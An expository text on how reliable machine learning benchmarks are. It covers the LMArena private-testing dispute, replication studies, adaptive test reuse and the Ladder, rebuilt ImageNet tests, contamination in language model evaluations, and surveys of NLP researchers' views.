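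Choosing the best of many scores helps a company even if all its versions are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other companies' models ranked between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the difference was within the margin of error of about 20 points either way. That is true, but a company that can pick its favourite score benefits from this kind of error. With 27 identical copies and the same margin, the best would look about 20 points better than it was.

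The two sides disagree about how large the advantage is and how long it lasts. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect, but their paper inconsistently reports a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions are assumed to differ. It estimated a gain of 11 points after 50 private versions and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new people vote on the released model.

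LMArena is right that the effect of luck on a score fades as new votes come in. But a company's versions usually differ, and it can release the one that Arena voters like best. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger Cohere model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Any part of that gap that isn't luck will remain, however many new votes are added. LMArena considers this kind of selection a service, because it thinks a benchmark should help companies find their best model. The software developer Simon Willison complained that LMArena's first replies had ignored the main problem, which is that companies can hide their failed attempts.

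Access to data was also unequal. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights shared 29.7%. LMArena replied that it deliberately shows the best models more often to give users better answers. It also said that open models appeared in 40.9% of contests, not 8.8% as the critics claimed. Most of that disagreement is about which models count as open. Singh and colleagues' figure of 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding the 29.7% for models with downloadable weights brings their total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's.

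The data could be valuable for training. The team trained one version of a model on a mixture in which 70% of the examples came from the Arena, and another version without Arena examples. The first won 49.9% of comparisons on ArenaHard, a test drawn from Arena questions, compared with 23.5% for the second. The Arena examples improved results on other tasks only a little. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and that an AI model picks the winners, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Singh and colleagues partly answer this objection in the paper by reporting that ArenaHard results correlate closely with Arena ratings.

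LMArena also denied that its policy was secret, pointing out that it had published rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. It promised to state explicitly that every provider may test several versions, which suggests the published rules had not made this clear. If a provider tests more than ten versions at once, LMArena will now mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

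Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score, including those of versions that companies withdraw, but LMArena's announced changes do not include this. Without those scores, outsiders cannot tell whether private testing led a company to release a model that pleased voters instead of one that was better at other work.

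## Re-running published results

Marie and colleagues' audit of translation papers could show that a claim lacked evidence, but not that it was false. Finding out whether a published result is true usually requires reproducing it. In most sciences this means repeating the study with new participants or samples. Benchmark researchers can also rebuild the test from fresh material and run the old systems on it. If the systems had only adapted to the old questions, their scores should drop sharply on the new ones.

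When a re-run falls short of the published result, the original may have been partly luck, or the re-run may have differed in some way that mattered. Most disputes about re-runs are over which of these explanations is right.

### Repeating 100 psychology studies

The psychology project that replicated 39% of its findings is still the usual point of reference. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, reported in *Science* on 100 studies that three leading psychology journals had published in 2008. The teams used the original materials where they could get them, asked the original researchers to comment on their plans, and recruited enough participants to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the original size. They measured success in several ways:

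- Of the original studies, 97 had reported a statistically significant effect. If all 97 effects had been real and as large as reported, about 89 of the repeats should have been significant too, but only 35 were.
- The average effect, expressed as a correlation, fell from 0.40 to 0.20.
- 47% of the original effects lay within the margin of error of the repeat.
- The figure of 39% is the teams' own judgement of how many results they had replicated.
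- When they pooled the old and new data, 68% of the effects were significant.

The last figure is inflated because the pooled data include the original results, and journals strongly prefer significant ones. That preference alone can make effects look smaller when studies are repeated. Suppose the true correlation is 0.20 and many laboratories test 60 people each. At that sample size, a correlation must reach about 0.25 to be significant. If journals print only the significant results, every published estimate of this effect is at least a quarter too high, even though nobody was dishonest.

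Daniel Gilbert, Gary King and two colleagues made the main objection in *Science* in 2016, arguing that many of the repeats were not really the same study. One original had asked Israelis to imagine the consequences of military service, and the repeat asked Americans to imagine the consequences of a honeymoon. They also found that repeats succeeded about 60% of the time when the original researchers had endorsed the plan, and about 15% when they had not. But researchers who privately doubted their own result may have been slower to endorse a repeat of it, so this comparison cannot show that poor copying caused the failures.

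In 2020 Charles Ebersole and colleagues tested this objection directly. They returned to ten of the studies whose original researchers had raised concerns, revised the replication plans with expert reviewers, and ran both the old and the revised versions in several laboratories. The median correlation was 0.05 with the revised plans and 0.04 with the old ones, compared with 0.37 in the original studies, so the revisions did not restore the effects in these ten studies. Ten studies are too few to settle the matter for all of psychology, and the project does little to explain why a given effect disappeared.

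### Improvements that do not add up

A machine learning experiment should be easier to repeat than one that needs human participants, but the comparison between methods is often its weak point. A paper typically reports that a new method beats a baseline, an older method used as the standard, and the gain looks larger if the researchers put little effort into the baseline.

Timothy Armstrong, Alistair Moffat, William Webber and Justin Zobel examined this problem in document retrieval, the task of finding the documents that answer a query. For *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (2009), they collected the scores that papers at two leading conferences had reported on the TREC test collections over the previous decade. Dozens of papers claimed improvements, many of them statistically significant. But the baselines often scored below the median system from the original TREC workshop, and only a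 handful of papers beat the best one. The four researchers also ran five publicly available search systems, in 17 configurations, on nine collections from 1994 to 2005. They compared each year's workshop entries with these same systems and found no overall improvement.

Suppose the best document retrieval system so far scores 0.30 on some test collection. Ten papers each start from a simple system that scores 0.20, add one new idea, and reach 0.22. Each paper truthfully reports a 10% gain. If the gains compounded, a system with all ten ideas would score about $0.20 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 0.52$. But the ideas may all fix the same weakness in the simple system, one that the best system never had. Combining them might then give only 0.23, and the record would still be 0.30. Re-running the experiments would reproduce all ten results, yet document retrieval would be no better than before.

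Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach found something similar in recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products. In 2019 they took 18 neural methods recently presented at leading conferences, and could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. They then tuned some much simpler methods, such as recommending what people with similar tastes have liked, as carefully as researchers usually tune their own new methods. The simple methods often beat six of the seven neural ones. The seventh beat the simple methods, but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear method.

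In 2017 Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom gave several neural language models the same large amount of automatic tuning. The LSTM, a standard design from the 1990s, beat the newer designs that had supposedly replaced it and set records on two benchmarks.

These studies are strong evidence against particular claims, because the older methods could easily have lost the comparisons but didn't. They are less useful for predicting how a field will develop. In 2019 Wei Yang and colleagues reported that the best results on one widely used retrieval collection were ten years old, and that only one of five recent neural models clearly improved a strong baseline. Yet the TREC comparison that Church and Kordoni praise shows that neural language models soon did improve document search, so a decade of illusory gains doesn't necessarily mean that a field has chosen a hopeless method.

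Some NLP results are hard to re-run, especially those that depend on human judges. Anya Belz and colleagues reported in 2023 that only 13% of the papers they considered had few enough obstacles and enough available information to be repeated. They also found flaws in all but one of the experiments they selected. Reiter, in *Make your next experiment a bit better*, describes objecting to data contamination and useless metrics as a reviewer and being told that plenty of papers at prestigious conferences have the same faults. This is one reviewer's experience, but it suggests why flawed results can stay in circulation.

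### The cost of reusing a test

A careful comparison can still mislead if researchers have used the same test too often. In adaptive reuse, they score a model, see what helped, change the model and score it again. The model then depends on the test items even if nobody has trained it on them.

Suppose that researchers score $k$ models on $n$ test items. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* compares two cases. If they fixed all the models in advance, the largest error in any of the scores grows roughly as

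$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}},$$

but if they chose each model in the light of earlier scores, it can grow as fast as

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}.$$

With 10,000 items and 1,000 models, and ignoring constants, these come to about 0.03 and 0.32. An error of 3 percentage points is tolerable for many purposes, but one of 32 points would make the leaderboard almost worthless.

The difference comes from counting the models that might have been tested. If 1,000 models are fixed in advance, only 1,000 scores have to be roughly right at once. An adaptive researcher picks the second model after seeing the first score, which can take $n+1$ values, each of which might lead to a different choice. After $k$ rounds there are up to $(n+1)^k$ possible models. The error depends on the logarithm of the number of possible models, which is $k\log(n+1)$, compared with $\log k$ for $k$ fixed models.

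A cheat can exploit this on a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions by submitting 1,000 lists of random answers and keeping the 500 or so that score above 50%. The kept lists typically score about 50.4%. The cheat then answers each question the way most of the kept lists do, which combines their small advantages into a score that should be about 57%. The final list would still get only 50% on new questions. Picking the best of the 1,000 random lists would give about 51.6%. The gain is 7 points rather than the 32 the formula gives, because the formula leaves out constants, but many papers report improvements smaller than 7 points.

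### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a leaderboard that reveals much less. It works as follows:

1. The organisers score each new submission on the hidden test.
2. If the score beats the best so far by more than a set margin, they publish it, rounded, as the new best.
3. Otherwise they publish the old best again and reveal nothing else.

Scores cannot exceed 100%, so with a margin of one percentage point the published figure can change at most about 100 times, however many submissions arrive. The cheat with random lists learns almost nothing, since nearly all the lists get the same reply. Blum and Hardt proved that the error of the best published score grows no faster than

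$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}.$$

For 10,000 items and 1,000 submissions, this is about 0.12, again ignoring constants. With a million submissions, it is only about 0.13. The drawback is that most competitors never learn their exact score.

They also tested a version that sets its own margin, using 1,785 real submissions to a contest on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions. Its ranking was very close to Kaggle's, and the few swaps among the top ten were not statistically significant. This shows that the Ladder does little harm in an ordinary contest, but this one had little overfitting to prevent.

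Blum and Hardt also explained why ordinary benchmarks might survive without such protection. A researcher who uses the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats the record is doing much the same thing as the Ladder. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) gives another possible explanation, which is that models resemble one another. If a thousand models make mostly the same mistakes, testing them all is more like testing a few. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) showed that overfitting is harder when there are many possible answers, as in ImageNet with its 1,000 classes.

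### Rebuilding ImageNet's test

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked whether years of reuse had spoiled two popular tests. For ImageNet, they collected new photographs from the original source, Flickr, dating from about the same period. They hired online workers to check the labels under the original instructions, and kept 10,000 images. They did the same on a smaller scale for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Then they ran dozens of published models on the old and new tests.

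Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10, but the order of the models hardly changed:

| Model | Old ImageNet test | New test | Rank on old test | Rank on new test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Chance can't explain the drop, since it would move a score on 10,000 images by only about one point. If adaptive reuse were the cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most feedback to learn from. They lost slightly less than the old ones. On ImageNet the new score was roughly

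$$1.11 \times \text{old score} - 20.2,$$

in percentage points, so a one-point gain on the old test was worth 1.1 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues admit that reuse might have inflated all the scores by about the same amount, which their design could not detect.

Their preferred explanation is that the new images were slightly harder. They had recorded how many workers picked each image as an example of its class, and they built two more test sets from images picked more often. Models scored about 12 points worse on the main set than on the original test, but about 2 points better on the easiest of the three. All the images were correctly labelled. In 2020, Logan Engstrom and colleagues reanalysed the data and traced most of the drop to noise in these counts. Only about ten workers had seen each image, and the new pool contained more poor examples than ImageNet, so many images that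 looked like good matches were really harder. After they corrected for this, only about 3.6 points of the drop remained unexplained.

In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt recreated ImageNet by searching web captions instead of having people look at the pictures. Models trained on the original ImageNet did much worse on the new dataset, which they attribute to people favouring stereotypical examples when choosing images by eye. A claim that a system recognises 83% of objects therefore depends heavily on how the photographs were chosen.

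Kaggle's records allow a cleaner test of adaptive reuse, because the company usually splits its test items at random, so both parts come from the same source. Competitors see their scores on one part throughout the contest, and their scores on the other decide the winner. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared the two scores in 120 competitions, one of which had more than 35,000 submissions, and found little sign of overfitting. Even among the top tenth of submissions, the gap between the two scores was typically below one percentage point.

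The clearest exceptions had other faults, such as a split that was not random, a test set of only 90 items, or data from only seven people. Many of the remaining gaps were larger than chance would predict, so some mild overfitting probably occurred. Contests also last for months, while researchers have used ImageNet for more than a decade. Still, the study and the rebuilt test together make it unlikely that progress in image recognition during the 2010s came mainly from reusing the same test set.

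### A dataset as unlike ImageNet as possible

The rebuilt test used the same classes, website and trained models, so the methods might have been good only at ImageNet's kind of problem. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this in *ImageNot* with a dataset that matched ImageNet in size but little else. They chose 1,000 classes that ImageNet does not contain and collected 1,000 images for each from the web by matching captions to dictionary definitions. Nobody checked the labels, so many are wrong. A program could identify which dataset an image came from 97% of the time.

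They then trained nine designs from scratch, from AlexNet (2012) to models from the early 2020s. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot and from 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine finished in the same order on both. Nine items can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The best model was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

Someone who knows the expected ranking can easily produce it by adjusting models until they fall into that order. To guard against this, Salaudeen and Hardt gave every design the same tuning budget and widened the search only if a model failed to train at all. A few of the rankings were still fragile. When Salaudeen and Hardt blurred or cropped the test images, the top two designs changed places, though this happened on both datasets.

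Salaudeen and Hardt's experiment shows that designs that succeeded on ImageNet also succeed elsewhere, which is important. It doesn't quite support their suggestion that a different benchmark might have led the field to the same designs, because all nine designs had already succeeded on ImageNet, which is why people remember them. The experiment could not include a design that its inventors dropped after it scored badly in 2014, so it leaves open whether another benchmark would have led researchers to keep some of the designs they dropped because of ImageNet.

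Moritz Hardt generalizes from results like these in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, where he calls rankings "the primary scientific export of machine learning benchmarks". Freiesleben and Zezulka read ImageNet scores in the same way and add that the rankings are also largely consistent under different scoring rules, though less so for finer comparisons.

### When the ranking changes

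The thesis has limits even for images. Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, tested models with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical tasks, such as classifying satellite images or photos from wildlife cameras. On several of these tasks, models with higher ImageNet accuracy did not reliably do better. ImageNot differs from ImageNet in content but is also a collection of web pictures in 1,000 classes, so model rankings may be more likely to hold between those two datasets than between ImageNet and satellite images.

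Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Benchmark Lottery* how much a ranking can depend on the choice of tasks. They took the scores of about 55 language models on the eight SuperGLUE tasks and recalculated the ranking for every possible selection of tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks produced six different winners and almost 60 different top threes. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that a method can look superior because it suits the tasks the community happened to adopt, and that it then improves further because it attracts more researchers and tuning.

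The evidence is less damaging to Hardt than it first appears, because the 55 models were nearly equal and almost any change will reorder such models. They came from a 2021 study by Sharan Narang and colleagues, which re-implemented many proposed changes to the transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, and found that most made no meaningful difference. Most of the nine designs in ImageNot differed widely in performance. The two results agree if benchmarks rank large improvements reliably and small ones badly. That is still a serious problem for a field in which many papers rest on small improvements, because those improvements decide which papers reviewers accept.

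Dehghani and colleagues also describe areas without a settled benchmark, including recommender systems, where researchers can choose datasets that suit their method. That freedom probably contributed to the weak results that Dacrema and colleagues found. A fixed benchmark can also favor the wrong method, but researchers who choose their own can nearly always find one on which their method wins.

### Re-testing language models

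Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that Hardt himself now regards benchmarks as "fundamentally broken", though fixable. Among the reasons his essay gives why the stable rankings of the ImageNet era may not carry over to language models is that everyone then trained on the same images, whereas language models learn from different, mostly undisclosed collections of text, and one may have seen far more material that resembles the test. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues make the same objection in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), arguing that rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them.

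A second difficulty is that tests of language models combine many tasks into one ranking. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and B beats A on a third. If we rank models by their average position, A leads with 1.33 to B's 1.67. Now add two models that lose to B on every task but beat A on the third task. A drops from second to fourth on that task, its average becomes 2, and B takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed.

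The most direct check is to test models on newly written questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI had people write more than 1,000 school mathematics problems to match the style and difficulty of GSM8K. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and whole families of models did worse at almost every size, while the leading models' scores hardly dropped. In the ImageNet result, by contrast, all models' scores fell together. Unequal drops can change a ranking, lowering the models whose developers had been careless about contamination. In 2025 Mislav Balunović and colleagues tested models on new mathematics competitions as soon as the problems appeared, and found strong signs that the 2024 edition of the AIME exam had leaked into training data.

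Rewording the questions is a milder change. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, used GPT-4o mini to write five new versions of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six well-known tests, and gave them to 34 models. Scores fell significantly, while the ranking stayed fairly stable. But the models' average scores ranged from 24%, no better than guessing among four answers, to 87%. With a spread that wide, scores could shift a good deal without changing the overall ranking much, so the result is weak evidence about the order of, say, the best three.

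*Gold vs. Translation* (2026) compares how 29 models rank on exams written in the local language and on translations of MMLU, a large English multiple-choice test. It measures agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For three of the local tests, in Swedish, Estonian and Lithuanian, $\tau$ was 0.89, 0.88 and 0.87, and the same five models led each pair of rankings. The 29 models form 406 pairs, so a $\tau$ of 0.89 means that the two rankings order about 22 pairs differently. For a test that draws on knowledge of Sweden, $\tau$ was only 0.51, or about 100 pairs ordered differently.

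The paper warns against reading too much into the high figures. Strong models tend to do well on nearly everything, so a translated test could rank them correctly without measuring knowledge of the language. Someone choosing a model for Swedish public services would learn more from the Swedish test, where the rankings differ.

On this evidence, language models usually keep roughly the same ranking on a new version of a test. The order near the top is less reliable, and so is any ranking of models that differ in their exposure to the questions. Those are the comparisons that matter most when companies announce a new record.

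Adaptive reuse may be a bigger danger for language models too. The Ladder protects a leaderboard that ranks models by one criterion. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, studied leaderboards that let users weigh several criteria, such as accuracy on different tasks, safety and cost. Suppose three models have error rates on two tasks of 10% and 90%, 40% and 40%, and 90% and 10%. Each is best for some user, so each changes what the leaderboard shows, and developers learn something from every change. With one criterion, the number of test items needed to keep the best score accurate grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Allouah and Duchi proved that it can grow with the square root once the number of criteria reaches about the logarithm of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, ignoring constants, the test would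 need 1,000 items instead of 14.

They also attacked copies of four real language-model benchmarks. Their program created thousands of random "routers", each of which sends every question to one of two existing models, and combined the promising ones by majority vote, much like the cheat with random lists. When the leaderboard showed only new records for the overall score, the attacker falsely took first place in 49% of trials on average. When it showed the task scores of each submission that no earlier submission had beaten on all tasks, the rate was 95%.

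No ordinary developer works this way, and Allouah and Duchi say they don't know how often the problem arises in normal development. Kaggle's contests were reassuring because they had a second set of test items that competitors never saw. Public leaderboards for language models could also keep a hidden set and compare scores on the two sets after a year.

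## Asking the researchers

Since 2022, several teams have asked researchers whether they think the kinds of results they publish are worth having. Re-running an experiment can show whether a result holds, but it can't answer that question. The researchers' answers are weak evidence about what a method will eventually achieve, but researchers know better than anyone else what they want from their field and what they feel obliged to do instead.

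### The NLP Community Metasurvey

Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, report a survey that they ran in May and June of that year, about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They borrowed the idea from the philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers, who suspected that the received wisdom in a discipline is often what most members think that most members think. The survey had two parts:

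1. Respondents read a statement, for example that the field focuses too much on scaling up its models, and chose between agreeing, weakly agreeing, weakly disagreeing and disagreeing. They had no neutral option, but they could answer that the question was ill-posed or that they knew too little about it.
2. They then guessed how many of their colleagues would agree, at least weakly, by picking one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%.

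Michael and colleagues counted each range as its midpoint and averaged the guesses. If half the respondents picked 40–60% and the other half picked 60–80%, the average guess would be 60%.

"What Do NLP Researchers Believe?" reports a survey aimed at people who had written at least two papers for the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 answered, or about 5%. The United States accounted for 58% of respondents but 35% of ACL members, and Asia and the Pacific for 8% of respondents but 26% of members. Students also seem to have answered less often than senior people, and 73% of respondents worked in academia. More than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter, where researchers were already arguing about many of its questions, so people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take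 part.

| Statement, shortened | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense | 51% | 49% |
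| Most recent research on building explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough for practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |

Half of respondents thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as the grammatical structure of a sentence, would be necessary to solve some important practical problems. Women were more likely to think so than men (65% to 42%).

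Some of these answers are hard to interpret. Respondents asked whether "dubious" research meant unsound or unimportant work, and whether "on the wrong track" meant asking the wrong question or giving the wrong answer. Two people could therefore agree that most NLP research is dubious, one because they thought it unsound and the other because they thought it unimportant. The 67% is better evidence of low morale than of either unsound or unimportant research. Michael and colleagues also deliberately left "understand" undefined, so the even split on language models may partly reflect two uses of the word.

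### Misjudging colleagues

Respondents misjudged their colleagues most on scaling. On average, they guessed that 47% of their colleagues expected larger versions of existing systems to solve practically any important problem, but only 17% did. Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of large models in 2022 did not reflect what most researchers thought. They also mention that someone with no idea what colleagues think will probably guess about 50%, which pulls the average guess toward the middle when real agreement is very high or very low. This could account for much of the gap on scaling, and for the gap on benchmarks too.

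Uninformed guessing can't explain the answers on linguistic structure. Actual agreement was 50%, which is what an uninformed person would guess, but the average guess was between 31% and 38%. Respondents must have had some reason to think the view was unpopular.

Self-selection could more easily explain the gap on linguistic structure than the gap on scaling. If supporters of linguistic structure were about twice as likely as opponents to take the survey, the real share of supporters would be about a third, and the guesses would have been right. If doubters of scaling were twice as likely to answer as believers, the real share of believers would still be only 29%. Doubters would have to be more than four times as likely to answer for the real share to reach the guessed 47%.

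Such misjudgements can affect what people work on. Michael and colleagues describe a young researcher who avoids a topic she thinks important because she expects reviewers not to value it. Suppose three reviewers will judge her paper on syntax, and she needs at least two of them to believe that linguistic structure matters. If half of all reviewers believe it, her chance is 50%. If she thinks only 35% do, she will estimate her chance at about 28%, and may write about something else. When enough people make the same choice, few papers on the topic appear, which seems to confirm that nobody cares about it.

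However, researchers guessed on average that 65% of their colleagues thought the field paid too much attention to benchmarks, so misjudging colleagues doesn't explain why they went on chasing benchmark records. They may have continued because a record score is still the easiest way to get a paper accepted. Lack of skill may be another reason. Although 82% wanted more ideas from neighbouring disciplines, Michael and colleagues suspect that few NLP researchers know how to get useful results from them.

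### How changes of method felt from inside

Interviews let researchers explain their views at greater length than questionnaires do. For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues interviewed 26 NLP researchers for about an hour each between November 2022 and May 2023. They asked each person how the field had changed since the start of their career. They found participants partly through other participants' recommendations, and chose them to vary in seniority, employer and research area. About two-thirds worked in academia, and most were at North American institutions. Everyone had at least three publications, so the study largely leaves out people who left the field early.

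Participants described a cycle that repeats every few years. After an important paper, many researchers apply the new method to one task after another, which Gururaja and colleagues call the exploit phase. Participants considered this low-status work, "picking the low-hanging fruit", but one joked that a list of such papers would look much like a list of their own most cited ones. Once the obvious applications run out, an explore phase follows, in which people study the method's flaws or look for something better until a breakthrough restarts the cycle.

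Scores rise fastest during the exploit phase, so a field can look healthiest to outsiders just when its members find the work least interesting. Lakatos gave no credit for expected results, so he would probably have agreed with the members.

Participants disagreed about where the large language models of 2022 belonged in this cycle. Some counted scaling as exploiting a known method, because they thought more resources reliably bring better results. A minority thought the models were showing unexpected abilities, and counted scaling as exploration. Vasquez and the realists had disagreed in the same way about where one programme ends and the next begins.

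Older participants remembered the years before benchmarks, when everybody knew everybody and DARPA supplied "patient money". Some missed those years. Others said benchmarks had helped the field abandon elegant methods that didn't work. By 2022 many still thought benchmarks necessary, but nearly all found them increasingly insufficient. Participants said an improved score was the only result reviewers accepted without further justification. This supports the idea that incentives keep researchers trying to beat records, though researchers may also prefer to blame reviewers for their own choices.

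Gururaja and colleagues add shared software as a cause, which the documentary history of benchmarking largely leaves out. Researchers once wrote most of their own code. By 2022 they mostly used a few free software libraries and the same ready-made models, and in 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the ACL's archive cited the language model BERT. New students could start producing results within weeks instead of six months. But a researcher whose idea didn't fit the libraries had to build everything alone and then compete with people who could use them. Gururaja and colleagues call this a software lottery, since a method may succeed partly because it is easy to run.

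Interviews can also uncover faults that don't show in a published paper. One participant described discovering, an hour before a deadline, that the students on a project had accidentally used two different programs for splitting text into units. The team decided that correcting the mistake could only improve the results, and submitted the paper as it was. The study had 26 participants, too few to show how common such episodes are.

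### Surveys of AI researchers since 2024

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) surveyed a broader group of 475 people and published their answers alongside chapters by a panel of 24 experienced researchers. Two-thirds of respondents worked in academia, and just over half were in North America. 75% agreed that a lack of rigour in evaluation was holding back AI research, and 8% disagreed. Bean and colleagues' audit of benchmarks supports the majority view.

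Other answers are less reliable. In the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, 79% of respondents disagreed that current perceptions of AI match the reality of the research. When asked how the mismatch was hindering research, 74% chose hype driving the direction of research. But only 36% of the sample (about 170 people) answered this part of the survey, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to do so. The second question was also worded as though a mismatch existed and did harm.

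The largest recent survey has a similar problem with who answered. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analysed responses came from about 4.3% of those invited. The survey mostly asked about AI's effects on society, but one open question is relevant to the field's direction. It asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that worried them most about AI, and 5.1% named hype. The AAAI asked a different question, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, and people pick a complaint from a list more readily than they volunteer it.

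A questionnaire's wording can also put off people who disagree with its premises. In 2023, researchers running a series of surveys on the future of AI invited about 20,000 people to answer questions, including some about the probability of AI causing human extinction. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, declined because he thought the questions promoted the idea that AI poses such a threat, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the same survey for treating researchers as forecasters, which they say hides the researchers' uncertainty and disagreement.

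Opinions also vary by country. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, participants familiar with Chinese AI research reported widespread scepticism that AI will rapidly improve itself. China accounted for 3% of the Metasurvey's respondents but 9% of the ACL's members, so a more representative sample might have given different answers on scaling too.

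Researchers' answers also vary with where they work. In the Metasurvey, 82% of academics thought private firms had too much influence on the field, compared with 58% of respondents in industry. Each group has an interest in its answer, since academics compete with firms for staff and attention, and people in industry work for those firms.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Half of the Metasurvey's respondents expected that some important problems would require explicit linguistic structure. Four years later, the leading systems translate, summarise and converse without it. *Language, Language Models, and What We're Talking About* (2026) describes the role of linguistic theories in developing current models as "little or absent", and *Large language models have learned to use language* (2025) argues that learning language from data works. The respondents' prediction now seems more likely to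 be false than true, though it covered only "some" problems, so a single important problem that requires explicit structure would confirm it.

The 83% who denied that scaling would be enough have a better defence. The statement covered only techniques established by 2022, and developers have since added new training methods as well as computing power, so the literal claim may never get a fair test. But anyone who took the majority view to mean that scaling would soon stop producing gains would have been badly wrong. Systems descended from the models of 2022 have gone well beyond language and proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

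The 72% who thought the field focused *too much* on scale were expressing what they wanted from the field, not making a forecast of this kind. A researcher who wants to know how language works, or wants funders to keep supporting several approaches, can accept that large models succeeded and still think they took too much of the field's effort. A survey is good evidence of what researchers want, as long as the right people answer it.

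Of the AAAI's respondents, 61.8% also said that at least half of an AI system's techniques would need to be symbolic for it to reach human-level reasoning. The systems that proved major theorems in 2026 make this look too high, because neural networks found the proofs. But symbolic programs checked some of those proofs, and nobody has said how to calculate the percentage, so someone could still argue for a large share. O'Donovan and colleagues quote another AAAI result, that 76% thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. This forecast is even harder to settle, because researchers disagree about what would count as general intelligence.

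Descriptions of what AI can't yet do have also gone out of date quickly. In the 2023 collection *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning*, Melanie Mitchell observed that no AI system came close to people on Chollet's ARC puzzles. In November 2026, a model using software adapted to the test scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to those puzzles. Mitchell was right at the time, but a student who chose a thesis topic on that basis might have seen the problem disappear before finishing. Andrew Gordon Wilson wrote in the same collection that nobody had taken even the most basic steps towards a system that could propose a theory like general relativity. The theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 don't refute him, because mathematicians had already posed the questions.

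Some predictions are not yet due. In 2022, 30% of respondents expected an "NLP winter" by 2032, with funding and jobs falling by at least half from their peak. Under that definition, if funding quadrupled and then halved, the field would be in a winter with twice the money it had in 2022. The prediction, shared by 61%, that one of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will take clear inspiration from recent linguistics or cognitive science at least has a date and a countable outcome. Most respondents to the AAAI's questions on hype wanted the community to keep a public record of such predictions about AI's capabilities and check it regularly.
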